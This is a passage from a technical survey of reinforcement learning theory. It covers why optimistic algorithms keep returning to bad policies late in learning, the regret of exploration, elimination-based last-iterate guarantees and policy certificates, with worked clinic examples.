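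The theorems compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent that learns from a reckless mentor may be reckless too. The mentor must have learned about the traps, or at least have habits that avoid them. Cohen and colleagues see an advantage in having the mentor act instead of just vetoing the agent's choices. A mentor may avoid a complex and dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

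## Why bad policies return late in learning

Without traps, an agent can recover from a bad policy and learn from it. Yet many standard algorithms keep returning to policies that have already performed badly, even after the agent has tried everything many times, and some follow these policies for longer each time.

### Bonuses that grow with time

The optimistic agent described earlier left the corridor in world B after about seven tries and never returned, because its bonus depended only on the number of tries. Many algorithms use a bonus that also grows with time. UCB, a bandit algorithm that many optimistic MDP algorithms build on, uses √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current episode and n is the number of tries so far. While the agent stays on the road, n doesn't change but t keeps growing, so its upper estimate for the corridor slowly rises. When the estimate passes 0.6, the agent tries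 the corridor again.

If the observed success rate stays at 0.1, this happens whenever the bonus exceeds 0.5, that is, when n is below 8 ln t. The agent has therefore tried the corridor about 55 times by episode 1,000 and 110 times by episode 1,000,000. Boone (2023) proves in *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* that, for two options, the number of tries settles at about 2 ln t divided by the square of the gap.

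The tries become rarer. After episode 1,000,000, about 133,000 episodes pass before the next try, but that try has an optimality gap of 0.5, the same as the first.

### Why the agent has to keep trying

An agent that permanently gives up on the corridor will sometimes do so in world A, where the corridor is the best policy. The agent with the fixed bonus had about a one in 100,000 chance of doing this. If it does, it loses 0.3 in every later episode, so its expected regret in world A grows by 0.000003 per episode and reaches 3 million after 10¹² episodes. An agent with the growing bonus loses only about 110 in world B over the same number of episodes. Low expected regret in the long run therefore requires endless retrying, as Dann and colleagues proved.

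Tighter confidence intervals reduce the number of retries. KL-UCB, a bandit algorithm with intervals based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would try the corridor about 1.8 ln t times, or 25 times by episode 1,000,000. This is the slowest growth possible for an algorithm that has low regret whatever the corridor's success probability, but the number of tries still increases without limit.

*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) extends this kind of result to MDPs. It considers algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every MDP of a given class. In a particular MDP, such an algorithm must have regret of at least about K ln T, where K is a constant that depends on the MDP. K reflects the least regret needed to collect enough evidence against every alternative MDP that looks the same under optimal play but has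 a different best policy. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that an algorithm can achieve this rate.

The agent doesn't have to retry everything. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* that a self-driving car has to learn not to run a red light at a crowded intersection, but not how best to steer after running one. In their analysis, the number of tries it takes to learn not to run the light still grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

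In some MDPs, the constant K is zero. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) gives an example with two loops that share some steps. The better loop has five steps and an average reward of 0.74. The other has three steps, and the agent knows from the better loop that one of them gives a reward of only 0.1. Even if the other two gave the maximum reward of 1, the average would be 0.70. The agent can therefore rule out the shorter loop without trying it again, and an optimistic algorithm's regret never exceeds a fixed limit.

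### Several bad choices in a row

When the agent returns to the corridor, it may try it several times in a row. Suppose the agent in world B returns after 110 tries. A failure lowers its upper estimate by about 0.003, and it goes back to the road. A success raises the estimate by about 0.006, so the agent tries the corridor at least twice more. Successes are rare in world B, so a visit to the corridor lasts only about 1.3 tries on average.

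Series of bad choices are longer when the worse option often succeeds. If one drug helps 85% of patients and another helps 80%, each time UCB returns late to the worse drug, it has at least about an 11% chance of giving it to ten patients in a row. Boone proves that UCB and many similar algorithms never stop producing series of any given length. Posterior sampling also keeps returning to the worse drug, but it spreads these choices out. For any fixed number of consecutive patients, there is a point after which no group of that size includes more than one who gets the worse drug.

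Total regret can be equally low in both cases, but the difference matters to patients, because several in a row get a drug that already looks worse. Boone adds that patients could exploit the pattern. Someone who knows that the last patient received the worse drug could wait until the algorithm switches back.

### The doubling rule

UCB updates its choice after every try, but in the continuing setting, UCRL2 and related algorithms run the same policy for a whole period. The period usually ends by the doubling rule, under which the agent computes a new policy once it has taken some action in some state as many times during the period as in all earlier periods combined.

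The rule saves computation, because optimistic planning is slow. It also limits the loss from switching policies. Each switch can lose as much as the diameter D, because the new policy may start in an unfavourable state. With ten state-action pairs, the rule allows at most 196 periods in a million steps. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) still uses it to keep the number of periods of order ln T.

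But the rule also makes the agent keep a bad policy for longer. Suppose the agent in world B follows the rule and has already tried the corridor 55 times when it returns there around episode 1,000. It then takes the corridor 55 more times before it reconsiders. The bonus becomes large enough for another return at about episode 1,000,000, which lasts 110 episodes. The next return comes at about episode 10¹² and lasts 220. The total number of tries is at most about twice what it would be without the rule, so the rule barely changes a regret bound.

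In an MDP, a bad period can include many more steps than extra tries. Suppose the clinic treats one patient indefinitely and has given the new drug 100 times when the patient was unstable. If it returns to the new drug for this state, it must use the drug another 100 times to double the count. The patient is unstable at only a quarter of visits, so this takes about 400 visits. Over that time, the patient is stable at about 33 fewer visits than on the standard drug.

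### The regret of exploration

Boone and Gaujal (2023), in *The Regret of Exploration and the Control of Bad Episodes*, introduced a measure of this problem. In the definition from their 2025 paper, an exploration time is a moment when the agent drops a policy that has the best possible gain from its current state and adopts one that may at some point take a suboptimal action. If t₁, t₂, t₃, … are the exploration times, the regret of exploration is

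RegExp(T) = lim sup_{i→∞} E[regret from step t_i to step t_i + T].

This measure is the expected loss over the T steps after an exploration time, in the worst case among very late exploration times. The loss from each action is calculated as if the agent acted optimally afterwards. In the clinic, the new drug's probability of working is 0.2 lower, and being stable is worth 5/3 more than being unstable, so using the new drug on an unstable patient loses 0.2 × 5/3 = 1/3.

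Boone and Gaujal prove that the doubling rule makes the regret of exploration grow in proportion to T, which is the worst possible rate. Their theorem applies to any algorithm that meets the following conditions:

- Its average regret per step tends to zero in every MDP of the class.
- It keeps each policy until the count N for some state-action pair has grown by at least f(N), where f grows without limit. Under the doubling rule, f(N) is N itself.
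- Its policies choose each action either with probability zero or with at least some fixed minimum probability.

The environment must be recurrent, which means that every policy keeps returning to every state. It must also be "explorative", which excludes environments like the two loops, where the agent can stop exploring, and environments where a tiny change in the rewards would change which actions are optimal. Almost no MDPs are in the second group.

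The proof uses the fact that the increase in counts needed to end a period grows as the agent keeps using its actions. For any T, periods that begin late enough therefore last longer than T steps. If such a period starts at an exploration time, the agent runs a bad policy throughout those steps and loses reward at a steady rate. The theorem covers UCRL2 and at least seven related algorithms, some with small adjustments to the conditions.

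### A rule that ends bad periods sooner

In 2023, Boone and Gaujal proposed testing the current policy as new data arrive. The agent replaces the policy when the policy's highest possible gain falls clearly below that of the best alternative. They proved that this reduces the regret of exploration to order ln T, but only for MDPs with deterministic transitions. The agent also has to redo the optimistic planning at every step.

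Their 2025 paper replaces this test with the "vanishing multiplicative" rule, which only needs visit counts. If a period began at step t_k, it ends when the agent reaches a state s where the policy would take action a and

N_t(s, a) > (1 + f(t_k)) · max{1, N_{t_k}(s, a)}.

Here N_t(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s before step t. The function f tends to zero over time, so later periods end after a smaller percentage increase in this count. Keeping f at 1 would essentially give the doubling rule.

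The simulations in the paper use f(t) = √(ln t / t), which is about 0.0037 at step 1,000,000. If the agent then returns to an action it has tried 110 times, one more use takes the count past the threshold of 110.4, and the agent replans when it next reaches the same state. If the policy uses only actions that the agent has already taken 900,000 times, the agent keeps that policy until it has used one of them more than 3,300 times in the period. The agent therefore reviews bad policies almost immediately but keeps good ones for a long time.

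This works because the counts of optimal actions that the agent uses regularly grow in proportion to t, while all other counts grow at most in proportion to ln t. If f shrinks faster than 1/ln t, the permitted increase for a rarely used action eventually falls below one visit.

### Why a few more tries are enough

Replanning helps only if the new data change the agent's choice. Whether they do depends on how often the agent has already tried the action.

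Each new observation changes the upper estimate by lowering the bonus and by moving the observed average up or down at random. If an agent in world B has tried the corridor 110 times by episode 1,000,000, ten more tries lower the bonus by about 0.021 and typically change the observed success rate by about 0.008. The drop in the bonus is larger, so the upper estimate tends to fall after a few tries.

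Suppose the agent has taken an action 900,000 times, and each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Ten more observations lower the bonus by about 0.00000003, but they typically move the average reward by more than 50 times as much. The fall in the bonus matches the typical random movement of the average only after about 33,000 more observations.

Boone and Gaujal call this contrast the "shrinking–shaking effect". During a bad period, the confidence sets for rarely used actions shrink quickly, while those for familiar actions barely change. The bad policy's most favourable gain therefore soon falls below that of the good policy. Under the doubling rule, the agent has the data to reject the bad policy by then but doesn't use them until the period ends.

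The proof turns this into a bound by showing that, with high probability, the agent returns to a suboptimal policy only while that policy can still reach an action it has tried fewer than about ln T times since the exploration time. In each bad period, the agent has a positive chance of trying that action. The total time it spends on bad policies is therefore of order ln T.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

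The main theorem concerns KL-UCRL, a relative of UCRL2 with tighter confidence sets. The table compares the orders of growth.

| Quantity | Doubling rule | New rule | Condition on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret for diameter below D | DS√(AT ln T) | DS√(AT ln T) | Shrinks no faster than 1/√t |
| Regret in one particular MDP | ln T | ln T · ln ln T | Always above zero |
| Regret of exploration | T | ln T | Shrinks faster than 1/ln t |

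The function √(ln t / t) meets all three conditions. The extra factor ln ln T is small, about 2.6 after a million steps.

The worst-case bound holds for every MDP with a diameter below D. The other two results for the new rule require that the MDP is explorative and that rewards of 0 and 1 are both possible for every action. The agent must also know in advance which next states each action can lead to, unless every action can lead to every state. In RiverSwim, for example, the agent would have to know from the start that no single action can take it from one end of the river to the other.

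The new rule also requires more computation than the doubling rule. With ten state-action pairs and f(t) = √(ln t / t), its theoretical limit for a million steps is about 33,000 periods, compared with 196 for the doubling rule. That is still far fewer than the million tests needed to test at every step. Boone and Gaujal (2024) found in *The Sliding Regret* that the new rule ran ten times faster than their earlier performance test in a simulation of RiverSwim with ten positions.

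The bound on the regret of exploration is asymptotic. It applies only in the limit, as exploration times grow, and doesn't give a step from which an operator could rely on it. Its constants also depend on the unknown MDP.

### Simulations

The 2025 paper compares the two rules over finite runs in small environments. One is a randomly chosen MDP with five states and two actions, in which every policy reaches every state. Averaged over 256 runs, UCRL2, UCRL2B (a version with variance-based confidence intervals) and KL-UCRL all had lower regret with the new rule. Their bad periods were also much shorter in the single runs shown.

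In a second experiment, Boone and Gaujal estimated the regret of exploration in a RiverSwim with three positions. Each run lasted a million steps, and they ignored exploration times in the first 100,000 to exclude the initial learning phase. They then took the largest expected loss over the T steps after any later exploration time. This loss grew linearly with T for all three algorithms under the doubling rule, but more slowly than T under the new rule.

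Some long bad periods remained, including one in the run of KL-UCRL with the new rule on the five-state MDP. Boone and Gaujal note that these are consistent with their theorem, which limits the average loss after an exploration time but doesn't rule out a long bad period in a particular run.

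## Bounding the loss of every policy by elimination

The vanishing multiplicative rule shortens bad periods late in learning, but the agent can still start new ones. Liu and colleagues ask for a limit on the optimality gap of every episode, with the limit becoming stricter as the agent collects data. An agent can meet such a limit by permanently discarding policies once the data show that they are worse than the best one.

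### The uniform last-iterate guarantee

An algorithm has a uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ_k ≤ F(k, δ) for every episode k.

The "last iterate" is the most recent policy, and "uniform" means that the limit holds for all episodes at once. F may grow only polynomially with ln(1/δ), and it depends on k through a power of ln k divided by a power of k. The exponent of k may be zero, in which case the limit never shrinks. Liu and colleagues call a guarantee near-optimal if F falls as 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors.

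Suppose Δ_k ≤ c/√k in every episode. A gap above ε is then possible only before episode c²/ε², so the agent makes at most c²/ε² mistakes of that size. This holds for every ε at once, which makes it a uniform-PAC bound of the best possible order in ε. Adding up the limits also bounds the regret:

R(K) ≤ c · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K) ≤ 2c√K.

If every suboptimal policy has a gap of at least g, the agent runs only optimal policies from about episode c²/g² onwards, and its regret never exceeds 2c²/g.

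The reverse doesn't hold, because a uniform-PAC bound limits how many mistakes an algorithm makes but not when it makes them. The algorithm that fails only in episode one billion makes a single mistake. For the limit to allow a gap of 1 in that episode, c would have to be about 31,600, which would also allow the worst policy in every earlier episode.

No algorithm can guarantee a faster rate than 1/√k on all problems. If the gap in episode k were always at most c/k^0.6, the regret over K episodes would be at most of order K^0.4. But for every algorithm there are bandit problems on which regret is of order √K. Telling apart two options whose mean rewards differ by 1/√K takes on the order of K tries, so the agent may still be choosing the worse one in episode K.

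On one fixed problem, the gap can fall faster. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (Zhan, Han and Zhang, 2025) proves that the expected gap of a well-known bandit algorithm falls as 1/k. The bound contains the factor 1/g⁸, where g is the smallest nonzero gap. For two options with a gap of 0.1, the bound becomes informative only after about 100 billion rounds, ignoring a further constant. It also applies to the average over runs, so it doesn't limit the gap in any single run.

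### Elimination step by step

Phased elimination is a standard method for a bandit problem with A options. Each round counts as an episode with a single step. In phases ℓ = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent:

1. tries every surviving option 2^(2ℓ+1) · ln(4Aℓ²/δ) times, rounded up;
2. computes each option's average reward in this phase;
3. discards every option whose average is more than 2^(−ℓ) below the highest;
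4. starts the next phase with the survivors and never returns to the others.

By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every average in every phase ℓ is within 2^(−ℓ−1) of its true mean. The best option then always survives, because two errors of this size can't put its average more than 2^(−ℓ) behind another. Any other survivor's average is at most 2^(−ℓ) behind the best option's, and the two errors can add at most 2^(−ℓ) more, so its true mean is at most 2 · 2^(−ℓ) below the best.

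The table shows the first phases for a clinic with two drugs and δ = 0.05.

| Phase | Patients per drug | Margin of error | Lag that eliminates a drug | Largest gap of a survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 207 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 931 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4,019 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 16,987 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

Each phase is at least four times as long as the one before and halves the largest possible gap, which gives the 1/√k rate. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap in round k is at most of order √(A ln(A ln(k+1)/δ) / k).

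Suppose the drugs help 60% and 50% of patients and the observed rates match these true rates. The clinic drops the worse drug after phase 4, which ends with patient 10,396. By then 5,198 patients have received it.

This protection depends on the clinic never using a discarded drug again. With probability up to δ, the clinic discards the better drug and then collects no more data that could correct the error. Like a uniform-PAC algorithm, an algorithm with a near-optimal ULI guarantee therefore can't have sublinear expected regret for all K.

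### What optimism lacks

UCB can't have a useful ULI guarantee, because it retries bad options forever. lil'UCB is a harder case. It is an optimistic bandit algorithm whose bonus depends only on the number of tries n. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the bonus is

√( (ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n ),

where ln ln n counts as zero for n below e. lil'UCB tries each bad option only finitely often and has a near-optimal uniform-PAC bound. Yet Liu and colleagues prove that on some problems its gap is at least of order k^(−1/4) in some late round k.

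Their proof uses two options with deterministic rewards that differ by g. The agent tries the worse option only when its bonus exceeds the better option's bonus by at least g. Before the last such try, the worse option's bonus exceeds g by at most order g². The agent makes that try only after the better option's bonus has fallen below this excess, which takes at least order 1/g⁴ tries of the better option. The last try of the worse option therefore comes in a round k of order 1/g⁴ or later, so g is at least of order k^(−1/4).

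The wait can be very long. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm tries the worse option 666 times in all. The last two tries come near rounds 380 million and 1.6 billion.

But the total regret of lil'UCB on this problem is only about 67, compared with 520 for phased elimination. Elimination explores more at the start so that it can later stop exploring for good. Liu and colleagues expect optimistic algorithms to have lower regret at first but higher regret later if they never stop exploring. In this example, UCB's regret would overtake that of phased elimination after about 200 billion rounds.

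An ε-greedy agent could instead reduce its probability p of choosing at random over time. The random choices add a loss of order p per round and supply about pk observations, which leave an error of order 1/√(pk). This loss and error are equal when p is k^(−1/3), so the gap also falls only as k^(−1/3).

A better way is to explore each option less the worse it looks. Hait, Li and colleagues call this "soft elimination" in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026). In the version they describe, an option that looks worse by g gets a probability of at most γ/g, so it adds at most γ to the expected loss. With γ of order 1/√(Ak), the total loss is of order √(A/k), the same rate as for phased elimination.

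The two methods protect individual patients differently, though. Soft elimination limits the randomised policy's average gap over its possible choices. With two drugs that differ by 0.1, this gap is about 0.0007 after a million patients, ignoring constants. About 0.7% of patients still get the worse drug, whereas phased elimination gives it to none.

### Eliminating policies in an MDP

In an MDP, the agent has to compare whole policies. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for finite MDPs assumes that the rewards are known and starts with a list of all deterministic policies. In phases m = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent:

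1. explores for a number of episodes that grows roughly as 4^m, each time running the surviving policy that promises to visit the most uncertain states and actions;
2. estimates the transition probabilities from these episodes, and from them the value of every surviving policy to within 2^(−m)/2;
3. discards policies whose estimated value is too far below the highest, and repeats the process with half the error.

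The exploration step resembles reward-free exploration, with uncertainty in place of reward, except that the agent may run only surviving policies. If it could run any policy, it might explore faster, but it could also return to policies it already knows are bad.

Trying every policy separately would take far too many episodes, because there are A^(SH) deterministic policies. Fortunately, one episode provides data on every policy that shares some of its states, actions and steps. The number of policies therefore affects the amount of data only through its logarithm, SH ln A. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every episode k is at most of order

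√(S³AH⁵ / k) · ln(kSAH/δ).

For an MDP with 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, the list contains 3⁵⁰ policies, or about 7 × 10²³. A computer that checked a billion policies per second would need about 23 million years to check them all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Backward recursion finds the best of all policies without listing them, but the algorithm has no such shortcut once some policies have been eliminated. They suggest that eliminating individual actions might lead to an efficient method.

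The guarantee also takes a long time to become informative. In this example, S³AH⁵ is 37.5 million. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Limit on the optimality gap | Episodes before it applies |
|---|---|
| 10 (the trivial limit H) | 375,000 |
| 1 | 37.5 million |
| 0.1 | 3.75 billion |

For comparison, the best algorithms for finding a policy within 1 of optimal need on the order of SAH³ = 15,000 episodes, fewer by a factor of S²H² = 2,500. So the ULI limit's dependence on k is near-optimal, but its dependence on S and H is not.

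For the first 375,000 episodes, the guarantee allows the agent to use the worst policy every time. The agent could actually run poor policies in this period, because in the first phase it has discarded nothing and chooses policies for their uncertainty, regardless of their reward. An early patient could well do worse under this algorithm than under an optimistic one, which at least looks for high reward. Later patients are better protected because, in runs where the guarantee holds, the agent never returns to a discarded policy, so the late losses measured by the regret of exploration keep shrinking.

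It would be simpler to run a PAC algorithm repeatedly with accuracy ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on, but each new run can explore with bad policies again, even though the previous run has already found a good one. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to adapt algorithms whose sample complexity depends only logarithmically on H. They conjecture that there may be a fundamental barrier to combining this logarithmic dependence with a ULI guarantee.

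### Is there an efficient algorithm?

Efficient elimination is possible in linear bandits, where each option has d known features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent doesn't need to list the options, so there can be infinitely many. In each phase, it selects at most d of the surviving options such that every other survivor is a combination of them with bounded coefficients. It tries only these and uses the results to estimate the others. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order √(d³/k), up to logarithmic factors. The method needs a solver that can optimise over the set of options, and calls it on the order of d³ ln d times per phase.

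As of late 2026, there seems to be no efficient algorithm for MDPs that limits the loss in every episode k to order 1/√k. The efficient algorithm in *Frozen Policy Iteration* has a uniform-PAC bound, which allows mistakes in late episodes. Several other papers from 2025 and 2026 prove "last-iterate" results, but the term covers guarantees of different strengths.

The closest result comes from work on constrained MDPs, in which a policy must also keep other expected totals, such as a safety score, above given thresholds. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) present an algorithm called FlexDOME in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. FlexDOME gives each threshold a penalty weight, raises the weight when the current policy falls short of that threshold, and shifts the policy towards actions that look good under the current weights. Such methods tend to oscillate,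 so FlexDOME adds terms that keep the policy somewhat random and the weights moderate. These terms fade as learning goes on.

Two of the paper's lemmas together imply that, with high probability, the gap in each episode k after an initial period is at most of order k^(−1/6). FlexDOME updates a single policy once per episode, so it avoids the enormous list. However, halving this bound on the gap takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at a rate of 1/√k. The bound on the length of the initial period also contains the factor H⁹, which is a billion for H = 10.

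The result assumes that some policy meets every threshold with room to spare (the "Slater condition"), and the algorithm uses the amount of room as an input. Its bonuses also depend on the total number of episodes, so the operator has to fix that number in advance. In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues divided the theory's safety margin by 100,000 because it was too conservative. The good results in those experiments therefore don't show how the version with the guarantee would perform.

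Tran and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for constrained MDPs, also under the Slater condition. The operator chooses an accuracy ε and sets the algorithm's parameters to match. With high probability, the final policy is within about ε of the best reward and misses each threshold by at most about ε. For finite MDPs, the number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε¹⁴ in earlier work of this kind and a lower bound of 1/ε². Their analysis also covers problems with very many states, if the agent can describe them by a moderate number of features. The guarantee does not cover the policies that the agent runs before the final one.

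Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that learns from a single stream of experience without resets and discounts future costs. After on the order of 1/ε² samples, its policy is within ε of the best with high probability. Unlike many earlier methods, theirs doesn't require knowing in advance how quickly the influence of past states fades. But the result requires an optimal policy that itself explores the environment sufficiently, so it doesn't cover problems in which good behaviour avoids most states. The number of samples also grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion for a discount factor γ of 0.99. Like Tran and colleagues' theorem, this result bounds the loss of the final policy but not of the earlier ones.

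Hait and colleagues' own result concerns games in which one player's loss is the other's gain, where discarding bad choices can backfire. They construct a game with three actions per player in which two pairs of actions are clearly bad, but only playing those pairs reveals a small unknown number that determines how good a third pair is. Players who discard the bad pairs early can never learn this number. Soft elimination keeps such pairs available at a low probability, and Hait and colleagues prove that it achieves a rate of 1/√k with high probability if the players see each other's actions. If each player sees only their own losses, the best possible rate with high probability is k^(−1/4).

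## Certificates issued before each episode

A more modest aim than limiting every gap is to warn the operator when a policy may be bad. In 2019, Dann and colleagues proposed that an algorithm should issue a policy certificate before every episode. It has two parts:

- a return certificate, which is an interval I_k that should contain the value of the policy for episode k;
- an optimality certificate c_k, which is a number that should be at least as large as the policy's optimality gap Δ_k.

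The operator sees both before the episode starts and can intervene. For example, a company with an automated customer service could charge less whenever c_k is above some threshold, because it can't guarantee the quality of the service.

### The IPOC condition

It is easy to issue correct certificates if they can be as loose as one likes. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so I_k = [0, H] and c_k = H are correct for every policy, and they are useless. The 2019 paper therefore also limits the size of the certificates. An algorithm has an individual policy certificate (IPOC) bound F if, with probability at least 1 − δ, all certificates in the run are correct and one of these limits holds:

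| Version | Limit on the certificates |
|---|---|
| Cumulative | c_1 + … + c_K ≤ F(K, δ) for every K |
| Mistake | At most F(ε, δ) episodes have c_k > ε, for every ε > 0 |

The interval I_k must be no wider than c_k. Certificates that always equal H are useless. They add up to HK over K episodes, so they break any cumulative limit that grows more slowly than K. They also exceed every ε below H in every episode, so they break any finite limit on the number of episodes in which the certificate exceeds ε.

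Since each certificate c_k is at least as large as the gap Δ_k, an upper bound on the certificates also bounds the gaps. A cumulative IPOC bound is therefore also a regret bound, and a mistake IPOC bound is also a uniform-PAC bound.

The operator can also use the certificates to find a good policy. If the certificates add up to at most 10√K after K episodes, the smallest is at most 10/√K, because it can't exceed the average. After 10,000 episodes, the operator can therefore pick the policy with the smallest certificate and know that its gap is at most 0.1. With only a regret bound, the operator would have to pick a past policy at random. If each episode has its own context, such as a patient's age and medical history, a small certificate applies only to that context.

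An IPOC bound still allows a terrible policy in episode one billion, which a near-optimal ULI guarantee would rule out. But the certificate for that episode must be at least as large as the policy's optimality gap, so the operator gets a warning before the episode begins.

### How the algorithm computes a certificate

The usual methods for evaluating a policy from logged data assume that the choice of policy didn't depend on those data. An optimality certificate also requires a bound on the value of the best policy, which these methods don't provide.

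An optimistic algorithm already computes an upper estimate of the best value. The gap is at most this estimate minus the true value of the agent's own policy, but the agent can't observe that value. ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates"), the paper's algorithm for finite MDPs, replaces it with a lower estimate. Before each episode, the agent:

1. estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from its data;
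2. works backwards from the last step, adding a margin to each action's estimated value, and chooses the actions with the highest upper estimates;
3. evaluates these same actions with the margin subtracted, which gives a lower estimate of the policy's value;
4. issues the interval between the two estimates for the starting state as I_k, and its width as c_k.

If the margins are large enough, the best value is at most the upper estimate and the policy's value is at least the lower estimate. The gap between the best value and the policy's value is therefore at most the difference between the two estimates.

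Suppose the clinic knows that stable patients stay stable with probability 0.9. It has given unstable patients the standard drug 1,000 times, with 500 successes, and the new drug 30 times, with 9 successes. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 for each drug, the success probability is between 0.457 and 0.543 for the standard drug and between 0.052 and 0.548 for the new one. The new drug's upper limit is slightly higher, so an optimistic algorithm chooses it for the next patient.

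If a drug works with probability p, the value of always giving it is 1.9p + (1 − p)p. For p = 0.548, this is 1.29, an upper bound on the value of the best policy. For p = 0.052, it is 0.15, a lower bound on the value of the new drug. The return certificate is therefore [0.15, 1.29], and the optimality certificate is the difference, 1.14. Both are correct, since the new drug's true value of 0.78 lies within the interval and its true gap of 0.42 is below 1.14.

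If the observed success rate stays at 0.3, the new drug's upper limit falls below the standard drug's after 32 uses. The algorithm then switches to the standard drug, with a return certificate of [1.12, 1.28] and an optimality certificate of 0.16, although the true gap is now zero.

In larger problems, the lower estimate needs special care because the agent's policy depends on the same data used to evaluate it. A common solution is to use margins that hold for every possible policy, but these are wider by a factor of about √S, where S is the number of states. ORLC instead builds its lower estimate around the value of the best policy, which doesn't depend on the data, and makes a separate allowance for the difference between the best policy and the agent's. With 100 states, this makes the main part of the margin about ten times narrower.

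The lower estimates also improve exploration. To set its bonuses, an optimistic agent needs to know how far its upper estimates might exceed the optimal values. UCB-VI bounds this gap indirectly, whereas ORLC can use the difference between its upper and lower estimates.

### Rates

ORLC has a mistake IPOC bound for MDPs whose transition probabilities are the same at every step. The number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of order

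(SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε) · ln(1/δ),

up to logarithmic factors. When ε is below about 1/(SH), the first term dominates and matches the lower bound. ORLC was the first algorithm to achieve this rate for PAC and uniform-PAC bounds. Its regret is of order √(SAH²K) + S²AH³, which is also the best possible rate for large K.

For larger ε, the second term dominates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps allows 800 million episodes with a certificate above 1, compared with 400,000 from the first term alone.

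Certificates can be uninformative for a long time even in small problems. The paper gives two versions of ORLC. In the simpler one, with δ = 0.05, the clinic's return certificate stays at [0, 3] until the clinic has given the chosen drug to unstable patients at least about 1,700 times. The other version has the same guarantee and narrower margins.

An agent can also use a certificate to decide when to stop learning. In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) present an algorithm that computes an upper limit on the gap of its next policy, and stops and returns that policy once the limit is at most ε. For small ε, it needs on the order of SAH³ ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes. Picking a past policy at random instead takes 1/δ² times as many episodes, or 400 times as many for δ = 0.05. However, the constant in the theorem exceeds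 10¹⁸, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop within a practical time. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) uses a similar stopping rule.

### Experiments with changing contexts

The second algorithm in the 2019 paper, ORLC-SI, handles contexts and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on the context's features. It has only a cumulative IPOC bound, and Dann and colleagues prove that it can issue large certificates infinitely often. In their example, two contexts with different best actions alternate. Whenever the agent uses an action in the context where it is good, the action's upper estimate in the other context rises slightly, until the agent eventually tries the action there again.

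One test of ORLC-SI used a simulated MDP with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode, where the rewards depended on ten context features. Four of these features were rare for the first two million episodes and then became common. A similar change could happen at a call centre when a regional outage brings in many unusual calls. The optimality gap and the certificates both rose sharply after the change, and the correlation between them over four million episodes was 0.94.

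In a bandit problem with 40 actions and ten context features, the correlation was 0.88 over eight million episodes. The paper also considers an operator who intervenes whenever the certificate is above 0.2. The gap itself was above 0.2 in just over 42% of these cases, so more than half of the interventions would have been unnecessary. A valid certificate errs by overstating the gap because it must allow for the worst case.

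A monitor that only checks whether the context is familiar can miss drops in performance. The researchers showed this by running ORLC on a bandit problem with 100 options and no context. The algorithm sometimes returned to bad options, and its certificates rose when it did. The simpler monitor would have missed every one of these drops because the context never changed.

ORLC also learned faster than UBEV and the variance-based version of UCB-VI on random MDPs with 20 states and 4 actions. Its advantage was larger with 50 steps per episode than with 10.

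All of these environments satisfied the algorithms' assumptions. In the first experiment, the context features became more or less common, but their effect on rewards stayed the same. If a drug's manufacturer changes the formula, the old data describe a different drug, and the clinic may issue a narrow certificate that is wrong.

Certificates also cover only the expected reward, so even a perfectly accurate return certificate wouldn't show that the clinic's best policy earns no reward for a quarter of patients. Certificates for the average of the worst outcomes would be more useful to a cautious operator, but the 2019 paper leaves them to future work.

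### Larger models and neural networks

For problems with too many states to treat individually, *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) extends uniform-PAC bounds from linear models to a broad class of nonlinear ones, but these bounds alone don't provide certificates. Steier points out that the usual assumptions about the form of the value function can rarely be checked in advance, and that using bounds for linear models with arbitrary neural-network features "can produce misleading confidence".

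Recent work on neural networks takes a different approach and bounds the return from test runs. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, compute such a bound repeatedly during training. Their algorithm, PB-SAC, maintains a probability distribution over policies. Every 20,000 steps, it collects new trajectories with the average policy of this distribution and uses them to estimate the expected return of a policy drawn at random from it. For long trajectories, the certified return is about

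estimated return − √( R² τ (KL + ln(√2/δ)) / (T(1 − γ²)) ),

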